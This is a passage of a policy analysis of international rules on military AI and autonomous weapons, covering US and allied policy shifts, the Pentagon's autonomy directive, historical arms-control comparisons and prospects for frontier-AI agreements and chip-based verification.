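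| Subject | United States under Biden | United States under Trump since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | drafted and led it | suspended work on it |
| REAIM summit texts | endorsed in 2023 and 2024 | declined in 2026 |
| UN resolution on military AI | for in 2024 | against in 2025 |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | for in 2023 and 2024 | against in 2025 and in the 2026 committee vote |
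| Treaty on autonomous weapons | opposed | opposed |

American opposition to a treaty continued after the change of government. The change can therefore explain why the United States gave up non-binding texts, but not why it opposes a treaty.

The resolutions had also changed, so the votes alone don't prove that the new president was the cause. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift on autonomous weapons to several factors, including the new administration, geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. The vote on military AI is stronger evidence of the president's influence. The 2025 resolution went further than the first mainly by adding three days of informal talks, which is unlikely to have made a government switch from yes to no. The Arms Control Association connects the American vote to Trump's goal of winning a race for global dominance in AI, and to the technology industry's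 claims that even mild international controls would threaten its work.

Republican administrations have not always opposed non-binding texts. Trump's first administration accepted the expert group's guiding principles in 2019, and Trump himself reached the Shenzhen understanding with Xi Jinping in November 2026. His second administration objects mainly to multilateral texts and forums.

A change of government may have moved Argentina in the same direction. It co-sponsored the draft protocol on autonomous weapons in May 2023. Javier Milei, who later became a close ally of Trump, took office as president that December. Two years later Argentina abstained on both the autonomous weapons and the military AI resolutions. The timing suggests that Milei's foreign policy was the cause, though Argentina may have had other reasons to abstain. In Britain, by contrast, the Labour government elected in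 2024 has kept its predecessor's caution about a treaty.

Treaties do not fully protect a commitment from a new president. Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, in 2020, both without a Senate vote. But the missile treaty had been in force for 31 years, while the United States left the non-binding Iran deal less than three years after concluding it. Leaving a treaty normally requires public notice and a waiting period, which gives opponents time to object, but leaving the Political Declaration required neither.

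The Geneva expert group's mandate ends in 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029, so the change of government has little chance of affecting its talks.

### The missing signatures at A Coruña

The A Coruña text of February 2026 received fewer endorsements than its predecessor in Seoul. Several delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. They told Reuters, in a report published by Dawn, that uncertainty about the relationship had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS points to European fears that the United States might annex Greenland, and to disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

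The delegates' account is plausible but imprecise, because a government might have hesitated either because it needed American help and did not want to annoy Washington, or because a text without the United States seemed pointless. Ten countries joined after the summit, which is consistent with hesitation but also with delegations waiting for approval from their capitals. Britain, France, Germany and Norway endorsed the text, so the tension did not keep all of Europe away.

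Other causes probably mattered too. RSIS thinks that the summit lost momentum because it was postponed, and that relations between the United States and China had also worsened. It rejects the idea that the new UN discussions drew states away, because the same two countries, the Netherlands and South Korea, led both efforts. Hiebert quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, on a growing gap between diplomacy, which emphasizes risks and limits, and armies' efforts to adopt AI quickly. Some governments also disliked the more concrete wording.

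The Political Declaration was about as concrete as the A Coruña text and gained more than 50 endorsements under American leadership, so concrete wording was probably not the main obstacle. The A Coruña text gained 45 without American support, which suggests that American leadership added only a handful of endorsements. The comparison is rough, since the two texts had different sponsors and reached governments at different times. Transatlantic tension probably explains part of the fall from Seoul's 61 endorsements, though no published evidence shows how much.

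### What alliances add to capability

The effects of capability and alliance with the United States are hard to separate because many of America's closest allies also have advanced arms industries. However, the Philippines and Thailand are allies with less advanced forces, and both have supported moving toward an agreement. Among the more capable allies, France, Germany and Italy support negotiations, while Britain, Japan and South Korea are cautious. If dependence on the United States were the main cause of caution, the weaker allies should be at least as cautious as the stronger ones. Capability therefore explains resistance to a treaty better than alliance membership does, but it does not explain the split among the stronger allies.

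Alliances are more useful for explaining who endorses non-binding texts. India and Britain are both capable states that have not asked for a treaty, but Britain endorsed the Political Declaration and the A Coruña text while India endorsed neither. Japan and South Korea also endorsed both. These governments are used to coordinating military practice with partners, and a shared standard for testing AI makes it easier to trust an ally's systems. States can have other reasons to sign, as Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text and wants a ban. Neither the United States nor Israel, one of its closest military partners, endorsed the A Coruña text.

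## Whether non-binding commitments change what states do

A non-binding text can change a government's written policy, for example by leading it to set up a review board for AI weapons. It can also change practice, as when an army holds back a drone that failed such a review, or lead to a treaty. Outsiders can usually see new policies and treaties, but armies seldom publish what they have decided not to do.

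A high rate of compliance among endorsers is weak evidence that a non-binding text changed their behavior, because states mostly endorse what they already intended to do. Suppose that 40 of 100 states already test AI weapons carefully. When a non-binding text on careful testing is introduced, 36 of those 40 endorse it, along with four other states that never change their practice. Compliance is then 90 percent among endorsers and about 7 percent among the other 60 states, even though no state has changed its behavior.

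Compliance alone is weak evidence that a commitment changed what a state did, and this is true of treaties too. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties partly because those treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. Better evidence of an effect comes from states that changed their behavior after signing when similar non-signatories did not, that gave up something valuable, or that kept a promise after it had stopped serving their interests.

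### The American directive came before the Political Declaration

The United States is the easiest endorser to study because it publishes its main rules on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive is an internal order, not a statute or a promise to other countries, and it applies until the Pentagon changes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

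The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

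The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" precisely. American officials call it a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for repeating the phrase in 2023 without clarifying it. According to Breaking Defense, that year's revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them, but imposed no major new limits. In the Pentagon article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote, "The core of the directive remains unchanged."

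The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States presented its first draft of the Political Declaration. The Declaration mostly repeats what the Pentagon already required of itself, including the ethical principles for AI it adopted in February 2020, so American compliance is not evidence that the Declaration changed US behavior.

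Even the directive's effect on practice is hard to see. A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now knows more than the public because it has required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of every waiver. If reviewers have ever stopped a weapon, they did so under a domestic order that officials have to obey, not a non-binding international commitment.

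The directive has most clearly influenced the vocabulary other countries use. Its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the description most governments now use.

### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year afterwards. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not use the phrase "human judgment". A new directive could keep the old safeguards or drop most of them and still comply with these instructions.

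A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent mistaken attacks on American troops and civilians. Gallego argued that 90 days might be too short to analyze the risks, and that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would expel American forces.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation, says that the government had not published a new version by late September. The defense committees in Congress may have seen one, since the law requires the Pentagon to notify them of any change within 30 days and explain it. Newer documents give only indirect hints. A memo of 30 November says that the Autonomous Warfare Command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon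 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes milestones for career fields, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but none for the review of weapons. Senior officials will find it harder to review each new system twice once a command exists to buy drones in bulk and adapt them quickly.

The Washington Post investigation also helps explain how the UN expert group's report lost its stricter parts in September. As Tan summarizes it, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text behind closed doors on the last day. Each side brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of most delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The two delegations removed the requirements of predictability and reliability, as well as one that a human review targets before a strike. Several of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's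 own directive, which requires weapons to "function as anticipated" and to use technology that the relevant staff can audit.

The United States' domestic safeguards did not lead it to support international ones. It helped to delete from an international text some safeguards that it still imposed on itself. One explanation is that it accepts such rules only if it can change them on its own. Another is that the deadline for the new directive fell in the same week that the expert group adopted its report, and a government that is rewriting its rules has good reason not to promise the old ones to 127 other states.

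The June memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made almost the same promise in 2022. The guidance was a rare example of a written government rule that matched an international promise on military AI, but a president could rescind it with one sentence. The rule may have owed more to existing nuclear policy than to the promise, and the Pentagon may still apply it under another document.

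Congress may make some of these safeguards harder to remove. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process and its rule on human judgment into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon and that the weapon record how it selected targets. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would extend the directive to software that helps plan missions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this extension a "big change."

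The Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the department down. Still, a statute would restrain a president more than the directive or the Declaration can. But its content would come from American practice, and nothing suggests that the senators were acting because of an international commitment.

### What other endorsers have done

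Britain and Japan have both published detailed rules on military AI since endorsing the first REAIM text. In November 2024 the British defense ministry issued a directive on "dependable" AI, which makes named senior officers answerable for its responsible use. In June 2025 the Japanese defense ministry published guidelines for research on equipment that uses AI. Officials classify each project by risk, and high-risk projects must pass a legal and policy review as well as a technical one.

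The case that non-binding commitments changed policy is stronger for Japan than for Britain. Japan endorsed the Political Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul Blueprint in 2024, both of which encourage legal reviews, and issued its own guidelines within a year of Seoul. But Japan had said for years that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, so it was promising to check for something it already opposed. Britain had adopted its own ethical principles for military AI in 2022, before the first summit. The international texts may have sped up this work or helped officials defend it against colleagues who wanted fewer rules. No published evidence shows that either ministry would have gone without such rules if the texts had not existed.

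Australia endorsed the same texts, but its commitments have been slow to reach soldiers. The army's formal doctrine does not yet include procedures for units that use AI in targeting, so an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, offers drafts.

As far as public records show, no government has canceled or retired a weapon because of the Political Declaration or a REAIM text. These texts are only a few years old, and they mostly call for careful procedures, which rarely involve visible sacrifices. Older commitments in other fields have had more time to influence what states do.

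### Missiles, satellites and cyberattacks

The Missile Technology Control Regime is probably the strongest case for non-binding commitments in arms control. Seven Western governments founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They follow common guidelines when they license exports, with a strong presumption against selling any missile that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. No treaty requires this, but members write the guidelines into their export laws, so a company that ships a controlled rocket engine without a license commits a crime.

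The Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of non-binding export guidelines, helped to end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing in the 1980s with help from European companies. Supplier governments tightened their controls, and the United States pressed Argentina to give up the project. Argentina did so and joined the regime in 1993. It was also short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, so the guidelines were not the only cause. They did not stop North Korea, Iran or Pakistan from building missiles.

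The guidelines also cover drones, and here the lack of a legal obligation made a difference. The United States wanted to sell more large but slow drones, and in July 2020, after failing to persuade the other members to change the guidelines, it announced that it would treat these drones as a less restricted category. It could do this without leaving the regime or winning a vote.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, five months after a Russian test had created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. That December 155 states supported the idea in the UN General Assembly, and nearly 40 have since made the pledge themselves. For three years after the American announcement, nobody reported another such test.

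Going three years without a destructive anti-satellite missile test is weaker evidence than it sounds that the pledge against such tests changed what states do. Four countries (China, the United States, India and Russia) each destroyed a satellite with a missile from 2007 through 2021, or about one every four years. If such events occur randomly at that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years is about 45 percent, even without a pledge. Of the four, only the United States has made the pledge, and it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. Most of the other countries that made the pledge had no such missile.

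The UN norms on cyberattacks have the worst record. In 2015 an expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging other states' critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on all states to follow them on 23 December 2015. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Governments now cite the norms as a common standard when they accuse each other, but the attacks have continued.

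In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye soon reported far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but it also found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise.

Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons but has proposed a UN treaty on information security, while the United States and its allies defend the voluntary norms for cyberspace. Russia and China have also proposed a treaty against weapons in space, and the United States opposes that treaty. Russia therefore has no general objection to binding rules on new military technology. It seems to favor them where it expects them to constrain its rivals more than itself.

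Of these commitments, the missile guidelines probably changed what states do the most. Unlike the others, they applied to companies through national laws that courts enforce, and they suited members that already had missiles and wanted to stop others from getting them. The texts on military AI ask states to restrain their own armies, and governments have put little of them into law.

### Mines and cluster munitions

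The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 changed what its members do. More than 160 states have joined, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stored anti-personnel mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have risen again with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

Selection explains some of this record, because many members had no use for mines. But Finland's army had long relied on them to defend its border with Russia, and Finland still joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them over the next few years. Britain, whose artillery fired cluster shells in Iraq in 2003, had destroyed its whole stockpile ten years later under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. By the end of 2023, every member of that convention that declared a stockpile had finished destroying it, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions in all. No non-binding text on military AI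 has led states to give up anything comparable.

The treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines had much less effect on states outside them. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Lithuania has since become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. In the summer of 2025 five members of the Mine Ban Treaty gave notice that they would withdraw. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

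The five states that left the mine ban treaty are a small share of its roughly 165 parties, but they have more reason than most to expect a land invasion. Finland stayed in the treaty for 14 years, then left when its army most wanted the weapon. A non-binding text would probably not have restrained Finland for longer, and it might not have led Finland to destroy its mines at all.

The Mine Ban Treaty also slowed the departures. Each government had to argue its case in public and in parliament, and then wait six months. A party at war cannot leave until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. Their objections gave Ukraine no reason to stop defending itself with mines, but they established that Ukraine was making an exception for itself and that the rule still applied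 to everyone else.

### Step toward law or substitute for it

Governments and campaigners disagree about whether non-binding texts lead to treaties or take their place. Campaigners for a treaty have treated such texts as useful drafts. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots urged states to support the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, provided nobody weakened it. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported for Reuters, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the non-binding text could lead to talks on prohibitions. On this view, early texts settle definitions and get governments used to the idea of limits, so negotiators have less to argue about later.

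Outer space is the classic example. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and in December it adopted nine principles for activities in space. No state voted against either resolution. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made most of these commitments binding, often in the same words. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both said before the first resolution that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The principles served as a draft for a treaty that both were willing to sign.

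Other non-binding texts have led to treaties even faster, and some have led to none.

| Non-binding text | Treaty that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| UN space principles, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | about 3 years |
| Guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, 1985 | Convention on Early Notification, September 1986 | under 2 years |
| Ottawa declaration on mines, October 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, December 1997 | 14 months |
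| Oslo declaration on cluster munitions, February 2007 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, May 2008 | 15 months |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | none | 39 years so far |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | none | 11 years so far |
| Expert group's guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | none | 7 years so far |

The non-binding texts that quickly led to treaties did so in special circumstances. The nuclear guidelines became law because the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and governments needed a text at once. The Ottawa declaration called for a treaty as early as possible, the Oslo declaration promised one by the end of 2008, and the governments behind them went ahead without the major military powers. Neither the REAIM texts nor the Political Declaration promises a treaty, so they resemble the cyber norms more than the Oslo declaration.

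The argument that non-binding texts are a way to delay law rests partly on how governments respond to pressure. A minister asked about killer robots can point to a set of principles, and the demand for a ban may weaken. Diplomats also have limited time, and a weak text can become the compromise from which later negotiators start. For years the United States offered principles while opposing a protocol, which gives this view some support.

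However, the states that endorsed non-binding texts have mostly not become less interested in a treaty, as they should have if those texts reduced support for one. Four of the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026 had endorsed the A Coruña text. The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons also kept their large majorities from 2023 to 2026, a period in which three of the four non-binding texts on military AI appeared. Russia and the United States, which did most to weaken the Geneva mandate, did not need a non-binding text as an excuse, since neither was endorsing any by then.

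Non-binding options could more plausibly delay a treaty when states are choosing what to negotiate. The expert group's mandate until 2028 allows either a protocol or a political framework, so governments that dislike the protocol can propose a framework instead, and tired supporters of the protocol may settle for it. A framework would be a credible step toward law if it set a date for concluding a treaty, as the Oslo declaration did. Without a date, judging by the space principles, it would lead to a treaty only if the leading military powers had already decided they could accept the limits.

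## What this predicts for agreements on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments discuss the risks of these models but have hardly begun to negotiate limits on them, so the explanations for resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons can be used to predict how states will respond to proposed limits on frontier AI. Some events since 2023 already conflict with some of these predictions.

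### Four predictions and what would refute them

Governments hesitate to rely on strict limits they cannot check. Limits on things inspectors can count, such as advanced chips and large training runs (the long computations that produce a model), should therefore be more likely to become binding than limits on how people use a finished model. A frontier training run occupies a building full of chips for months, while someone who wants a model's help with a weapon design needs only an internet connection. The prediction covers only strict limits, since states often accept vague treaties without any checks. A treaty with specific, demanding rules on the use of frontier models would refute the prediction if states adopted it before any limit on chips or training. If engineers demonstrate a reliable way to monitor chips and the leading states still refuse to limit anything, verification was probably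 never the main obstacle.

If unequal capability explains why some states avoid treaties, leading states will accept binding limits only when their rivals have nearly caught up or when they fear a danger that threatens them too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of launchers. The prediction would fail if a state with a long lead ratified limits that ended its lead, without fearing such a danger.

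Domestic and alliance politics suggest that the first agreements will be among allies or between the two leading powers, because few governments have to approve the wording, and that new governments will drop some of them. It would count against this if the United States and China both endorsed a specifically worded agreement at a large summit without an earlier version among allies, or if the American position on such agreements stayed the same when the presidency changed parties.

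A body that decides by consensus should not produce a treaty that a leading state opposes. Because this is nearly true by definition, the testable prediction is that leading states will not drop their opposition. The prediction would be wrong if the United States or China publicly rejected a draft and then let it pass a few months later.

### The summit declarations

Since 2023, governments have issued a declaration at each of four summits on AI, none of them binding.

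| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no |
| Paris, February 2025 | 62 states, the EU and the African Union | no | yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | yes | yes |

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which is a counterexample to the idea that allies go first. But the declaration committed governments to little more than further discussion of risks it called "inherently international in nature". The Seoul summit came closer to setting limits. Ministers there said they would work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and a group of leading companies promised to publish rules for handling such risks. China endorsed neither the ministers' statement nor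 a shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, nearly all of them American allies. So the more specific texts stayed mostly among allies.

The organizers of the Paris summit widened the agenda from safety to topics such as access and sustainability. According to Bruun and colleagues, some participants regretted that the program gave companies no clear opportunity to report on their Seoul promises. The United States declined to sign the summit's statement three weeks after President Trump took office, which fits the prediction about changes of government. The United Kingdom also declined, citing national security and "global governance", although it had started the summit series.

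The New Delhi declaration complicates that account, since the same American administration signed it. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could sign because the text contained only voluntary initiatives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, thought the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

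A few weeks earlier, the United States and China had declined to endorse the A Coruña text on military AI. The two February texts differed in subject and specificity, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered, but it does show that neither government was refusing every multilateral text on AI.

The United States also still drafts non-binding texts itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The statement came out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. A change of government changed what the United States wanted from non-binding texts more than its willingness to use them.

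### Agreements that leave defense out

The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. Their mandates cover only non-military uses. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between UN talks on military and civilian AI.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. The panel's 40 experts published their first report in July 2026 and made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize their evidence. All 193 member states took part in the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States had skipped the Dialogue's launch but sent a White House adviser, who spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that it has no mandate to meet after that.

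This is what the prediction about decision rules would lead one to expect, but it is a weak test, since nobody proposed a treaty. A government that dislikes global rules has little reason to block a forum that cannot write any. Keeping military uses out may also have made agreement easier. (It did not keep the subject out of the room. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue with another call for controls on autonomous weapons.)

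China is building its own institution. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. This shows that a leading power can go around a deadlocked universal forum, as campaigners did with landmines. But the organization's purpose is cooperation on innovation, and nothing so far suggests that it will limit what its members build.

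The most important exception to the pattern of soft law is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is the human rights organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the EU. Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle, and must offer remedies to people whose rights these systems violate. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day.

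None of those three states has asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Israel oppose one. They probably found the AI convention acceptable because of its scope. It does not cover national defense, so a government could sign it without changing any weapons program, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose to apply its duties directly to private companies or to deal with companies through "other appropriate measures".

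The convention is also a binding agreement on the use of AI that came before any limit on chips. It would refute the verification prediction if the prediction covered all binding rules, but not if it covered only strict limits, because the convention lets each party decide how to meet most of its duties. The United States signed the convention but must ratify it to become a party, and the administration that signed left office four months later.

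### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China moved quickly once they had something small to agree on. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. Within a week, both governments had announced the incident channel and a dialogue on AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press.

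Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said the US and China would use their dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions followed, with no published text.

None of these arrangements limits what either country may build. Both governments give up little by honoring them, because a government gains little from leaving its rival ignorant of an accident that might look like an attack. As with the joint statements on human control of nuclear weapons, reassurance is enough. On capability, the United States kept competing. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, its Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent told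 CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead and that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne reports.

The record with China therefore supports the prediction that two leaders can agree on a text sooner than a large forum can. It also suggests that such texts will leave out limits on chips. Inspectors could verify these limits best, because chips are the easiest part of AI to count. But chips are also the source of the American lead, so limits on them are among those Washington has least reason to accept.

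### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. A government could support developing the means to slow down without having decided to use them.

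The demand broadened in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile reply from China's commerce ministry to Amodei's essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Yet less than two weeks later, China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. Beijing most likely objected to a slowdown that would lock in its disadvantage, not to talking about the risks.

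*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for American legislation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them one by one. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators access similar to employees'. The law would also slow the use of AI to build better AI, for instance by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

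The responses disagreed about whether a national law could be enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The group thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would end up ahead if the United States slowed down alone. It therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a negotiated slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and warns against letting authoritarian states build AI first.

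Whether the United States needs an agreement depends on how long it takes to make powerful AI safe. If a few months of delay at the right moments are enough, the United States can use part of its lead and needs no agreement. If making AI safe takes five years, no plausible lead is long enough. The group's own model estimates that Anthropic's six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The disagreement over how long safety takes is mostly technical, and diplomats cannot settle it.

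| Proposal | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Research on tools for pacing AI development (open letter, July) | money and cooperation between governments, no treaty |
| Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies (Amodei, November) | national law |
| Waiting periods before stronger models help to build their successors (Amodei, November) | national law, plus an agreement with China if the waits use up the American lead |
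| Exchange of testing practices and an incident channel (United States and China) | a political understanding, which they have |
| A pause followed by a negotiated slowdown lasting years (AI Futures Project, December) | a treaty, in practice |

Presidents could start a slowdown in AI development with an informal agreement, but a slowdown that lasts for years would in practice need a treaty, because each side would want inspectors in the other's data centers. Companies own most of these data centers, so governments would have to change their laws to let foreign inspectors in. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 law that covers inspections of private chemical plants.

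Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to offer mutual limits and threaten to throttle trade if China refused. This proposal accepts the reasoning behind the capability prediction and tries to change the incentives. It might work, though China could respond by building its own chip industry faster, which would weaken the threat.

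### How inspectors could check training and chips

Training is attractive to regulators because large runs need many chips and a lot of power. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law, would need about 32,000 chips to finish in the same period. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. Newer chips are several times faster, but a site of this kind is still hard to hide.

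At a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the same calculation gives only about 320 chips, which would fit in one large room and use less than half a megawatt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning training runs above that size, so it also proposes tracking far smaller groups of chips, down to the equivalent of 16 H100s.

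An inspection system would begin by finding the chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so governments could register each chip at the factory and then visit data centers to confirm that it was still there. Keeping an accurate count would be hard. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China the year before. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, enough for four simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could legally buy because it was building its own supply, which an American register would not include.

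Inspectors would then need to check what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets. Suppose a company declares that a cluster is only answering customers' questions. Devices on the cables between the chips record samples of the traffic, and the company hands over a hash of each sample, as armies would for their strike records. Later, inspectors choose a few samples. The company reruns the declared program on a separate machine that both sides have examined, and the machine reports only whether the result matches. If the chips had been training a new model, the traffic would not match.

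*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. A cheater would have to defeat all of them. Another 2025 proposal, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would attach a small processor to each AI chip to check that the chip followed agreed rules. The chip and processor would be sealed together in a tamper-proof enclosure.

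Several parts remain unsolved:

- Chips that companies already own lack the new security features, and a state that has a chip in its own building for years can try to break the seal.
- Two runs of the same program on AI chips often give slightly different results, so inspectors need a tolerance, and a cheater might hide work inside it.
- Training increasingly involves having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and learn from the results. Most of that computation looks like ordinary use.
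- Researchers can find better training methods with far fewer chips than a frontier run needs, and a cap on large runs does not touch that work.

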